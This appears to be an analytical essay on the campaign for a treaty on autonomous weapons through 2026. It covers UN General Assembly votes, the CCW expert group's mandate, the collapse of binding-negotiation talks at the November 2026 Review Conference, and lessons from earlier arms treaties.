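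Evidence that autonomous weapons are being used has also grown. In 2024, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said reports of them in current conflicts were difficult to verify. By August 2026, the head of the ICRC's arms unit, Laurent Gisel, was telling reporters that armies already use them on the battlefield and in a wider range of environments than before. Experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026).

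The best-known suspected case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces there had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself, or that one had killed anybody. Such cases are hard to settle because investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether someone was piloting the drone. Many drones in Ukraine use machine vision to steer the last stretch towards a target. They may look identical to autonomous weapons on video, but they are not autonomous, because a pilot has already chosen the target.

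The objection is therefore a much weaker reason not to start, but it is still useful as a warning about drafting. If an operator approves a group of vehicles as targets and the software decides which to hit first, people could reasonably disagree about whether the operator or the software selected the target, and a treaty would need to settle that. Both sides can cite the lack of confirmed use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Objecting states can argue that there is no urgent harm to prevent, and the ICRC can argue that a ban is easiest before any army depends on these weapons.

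### Would a treaty reach the states that matter?

American delegates have warned that fixed standards of control could put their forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who face no such limits, according to Mako and Al-Thani. The United States also says that a treaty made without all the interested states would split the rules, and Ray warned against "parallel sets of rules". Stop Killer Robots (2026), by contrast, says that willing states should go ahead without those that refuse. Spoljaric supported this approach in a speech published by the ICRC (2024), saying that recent IHL treaties save lives even where some states have not ratified them, because they influence government policy and the arms industry's choices.

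The record of earlier treaties partly supports Hinds. The ban on blinding lasers was the most successful. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined it, and blinding lasers never became a normal weapon of war. But few armies had come to depend on them, and the protocol did not ban other military lasers, so states gave up little by joining.

The 1997 mine ban required much more of its members, who have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. India never joined, but it attends the members' meetings as an observer and told the UN in 2023 that it was keeping to a moratorium on exporting such mines. That fits Spoljaric's account, although India attributed some of its other restrictions to the CCW's mine protocol, which is binding on it. At the same meeting, Cuba said that it could not give up anti-personnel mines while it faced American hostility.

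Since then, countries that had given up the mines have decided they need them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which is not a member and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. States cannot leave the treaty during a war, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. Four of the five states that left also sponsored the 2025 version of the draft articles.

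The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, has had a similarly uneven effect. The United States did not join, but Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate had made sales difficult. In 2023 the United States sent cluster shells from its stocks to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine, which are also outside the treaty, have both used such weapons in the war. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

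Treaties affect states that have not joined them, mainly through trade, investment and reputation, and mainly in peacetime. They restrain a state much less when it fears invasion by a neighbour that has not accepted the same limits. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be hardest to uphold in that situation, where cheap autonomous drones might seem to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

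Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count mines and watch them being destroyed, but a software update might turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. The ICRC is right that states have concluded other weapons treaties without a verification system, although cheating would be easier to hide with autonomous weapons than with mines. The logs that the United States recommends could show afterwards who or what chose a target, if the state holding them were willing to release them.

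Non-binding measures share these weaknesses. A declaration has no more power than a treaty over an adversary that refuses to join, and a national review gives other countries no assurance if its results stay secret. Non-binding measures may attract more of the military powers because they involve less commitment, but a state under threat can also abandon them without giving notice.

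## What happened to the call for a treaty by 2026

On 5 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to world leaders for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their *Joint call* asked states to "launch negotiations of a new legally binding instrument" containing clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to conclude the negotiations by 2026. Guterres had already proposed the 2026 deadline in July 2023, in a policy brief called *A New Agenda for Peace*. The CCW's parties, who hold a Review Conference about every five years, were also next due to hold one in 2026.

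Three years was a fairly reasonable time to allow. In October 1996, Canada launched talks on banning anti-personnel mines, and states adopted the treaty text in September 1997. But those states were negotiating outside the CCW and did not need every military power to agree.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. In December 2023 it adopted resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The resolution required Guterres to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, and to invite views from the ICRC, campaign groups, scientists and industry. He had to report back within a year, but the resolution did not commit anyone to negotiate.

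More than 70 states contributed to the resulting report, A/79/88, some through joint submissions. Guterres summarised the replies and annexed them. Governments widely agreed that IHL applies and that people must remain responsible for the use of force. They disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, whether existing law is enough, whether any new rules should be binding and where to discuss them. Japan shared many of the concerns but did not want a treaty. It said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones and preferred to keep the talks in the CCW, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

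In his own conclusions, Guterres warned that "time is running out" and recommended a treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. It provided for two days of informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025. All 193 UN members could take part, including the dozens of states that do not belong to the CCW, but the consultations had no mandate to draft a treaty.

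In the 2025 resolution, states returned the subject to Geneva, calling on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots recorded 156 votes in favour in the First Committee, where UN members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. The United States voted against the resolution, after voting for those of 2023 and 2024.

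On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Review Conference, the First Committee called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reported a vote of 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The final total can differ from the committee's, as it did in 2024, when that year's resolution had 161 supporters in committee and 166 in the full Assembly.

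### Why a vote is not a promise to join

A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so voting for it does not commit a government to sign or ratify a treaty. A state takes on treaty obligations only by consenting to a particular text, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and in many countries ratification needs parliament's approval. The United States voted for resolution 78/241, and a few months later told Guterres in its submission that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. These positions were consistent because the resolution only called for views.

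Support shrinks as the request becomes more demanding. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, compared with the 163 votes in October 2026. By August, it had found just over 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that had declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. These counts cover different groups of states at different times, so they are only roughly comparable. The group ready to negotiate was growing, however, from the 42 states that had joined a statement to that effect in September 2025.

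### The GGE's three-year mandate

Six weeks after the 2023 appeal, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a new mandate. UNODA's *Final report* (2025) recalls that the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, and report to the Review Conference in 2026. The parties preferred that it finish before the end of 2025.

This timetable was hard to reconcile with the appeal. If the group used all its time, states would receive only a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2026, the year by which Guterres and Spoljaric wanted the treaty concluded. States could have met that deadline only if the GGE had finished early and negotiations had followed at once, or if some states had begun negotiating elsewhere, but neither happened.

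Disputes over procedure also disrupted the CCW. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the meeting restricted what observers could do, so delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and approved a report that set the dates for 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

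By the summer of 2026, supporters of a treaty were trying to start negotiations. In June, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the Review Conference as the chance to launch talks on a new protocol. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal on 25 August, six days before the GGE's final session began.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The official chairing a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference praised the group for reaching consensus on a set of elements, but the ICRC thought the group had mostly restated general principles of IHL. The report omitted the ban on unpredictable weapons, the part of the draft the ICRC had valued most, even though the ban had wide support.

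### Rival plans for the Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Ambassador Julien Thöni. It had to decide what the GGE would do next, and states disagreed about the timetable and the legal form.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining differences during negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, proposed taking until 2028, with fifteen negotiating days a year, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

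The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding instrument. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The table compares these plans with the final decision, using figures from the conference documents as reported by 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
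| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

A campaigner told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had proposed negotiating an instrument without first deciding whether it would be binding (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times, 2026). France and Germany had joined the 50-state call for a strict mandate in October, but Britain had not. Even the fastest of these plans would have produced only a draft by late 2027, so the 2026 deadline was already out of reach when the conference opened.

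### Five days and a night in Geneva

On the first day, a dispute over observers' rights held up the meeting. Reuters had reported beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They could not formally review how the convention was working, as a Review Conference ordinarily does, but they still negotiated over autonomous weapons.

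By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, equivalent to about three quarters of the CCW's membership. The campaign has an interest in a high count, but Reuters also reported support from some 100 states. That would probably have been enough to open negotiations if the CCW decided by vote.

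*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which supports a treaty, and he bases some of his account on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around the operative parts of Schialer's proposal to show that states had not agreed on them. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

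On Friday the draft used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. This was changed to simply a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". The next version omitted the presumption.

Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments on Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." The talks ran past their evening deadline and into Saturday.

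At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended shortly before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian.

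Russia was the immediate obstacle, at least in Løvold's account. But the United States had also opposed a binding mandate, so Russia's acceptance of the word "negotiate" would not have been enough to produce a treaty.

### What the new mandate allows

Under the decision, the GGE must draft an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. It must consider how existing IHL applies, what measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report, the group must then recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

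In 2027 the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The CCW's parties will hear a progress report at their annual meeting from 10 to 12 November and receive the group's own report in 2028. If they adopted a protocol then, it would enter into force six months after the 20th state consented to it.

The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the GGE was collecting elements for an instrument. The GGE now has to write one, and a binding protocol is explicitly among the possible results. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). But the GGE must still adopt its report by consensus, so any state that opposes a binding protocol in 2028 can block the recommendation.

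The Singaporean broadcaster CNA first headed its story *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. About three hours later, it changed the headline to one that began *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* and reported no firm commitment to rein the weapons in. The second version is closer to the text, because 2028 is the deadline for a report, not for regulation.

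In a statement on 21 November, the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to begin negotiating at once, but saw the large majority in favour of one as a strong signal. It again called for a treaty along the lines it had long proposed. Three days later, Spoljaric raised human control at the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war* (ICRC, 2026).

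### What Hinds got right and wrong

Hinds had some grounds for optimism when she told SWI swissinfo.ch in May 2024 that states had "a unique opportunity" to regulate these weapons. Only four states had voted against resolution 78/241, and the United States was not one of them. The GGE had just begun its new mandate, and Guterres was collecting governments' views. She was right that support was broad, and the number of states ready to negotiate rose over the next two years.

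When Hinds spoke, the GGE's timetable already made a treaty by 2026 unlikely unless states opened negotiations elsewhere. She could hardly have foreseen that the United States would start voting against the resolutions in 2025. But this change probably did not decide the outcome, because the United States already opposed negotiating a treaty in 2024 and Russia could block one alone.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

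Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners said much the same after the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, when UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, thought an outside process looked like "the only pathway forward". Five years later, no group of states has opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW. Many governments that want a treaty evidently also want the main military powers to join it, or at least do not want to be blamed for splitting the talks.

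The case for staying with the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, and a protocol they accepted would govern far more of the weapons likely to exist than a treaty among states that have few of them. This matters particularly to Japan, because a treaty without Russia and China would bind Japan but not those two neighbours.

But including these states in the talks helps only if they might eventually agree, and the CCW's history gives limited reason to expect that. Its parties last banned a whole type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers. The Guardian's claim that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years overlooks the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, but that protocol mainly deals with clearing up after a conflict.

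Willing states could instead negotiate on their own, as they did over mines and cluster munitions, or go to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations and adopt the resulting treaty. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

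The United States voted for that treaty but never ratified it. It opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the treaty banning nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison. In 2017, 122 states adopted that treaty at a UN conference, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons would require less of the military powers, since they do not yet typically use them, but the states that a treaty most needs to restrain could still stay out of it. The 163 supporters of the October resolution might not all back a process outside the CCW, either. They voted for the CCW's parties to negotiate, and some may want the talks only there.

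States can use more than one forum. On landmines they have both the 1997 ban and the weaker CCW rules, which still bind states outside the ban, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Similarly, the GGE could produce an agreed account, binding or not, of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, while willing states separately negotiate the prohibitions that the CCW's members will not accept. But opponents could use the outside talks as a reason to do less in Geneva, and small foreign ministries would have to staff both sets of talks.

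The outside route looks more promising for the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The GGE could not agree on that ban, and in November Russia would not accept even a general reference to prohibitions. Waiting until 2028 makes more sense for states that mainly want a common reading of existing law, because such a reading is much less useful if the largest armies do not share it.
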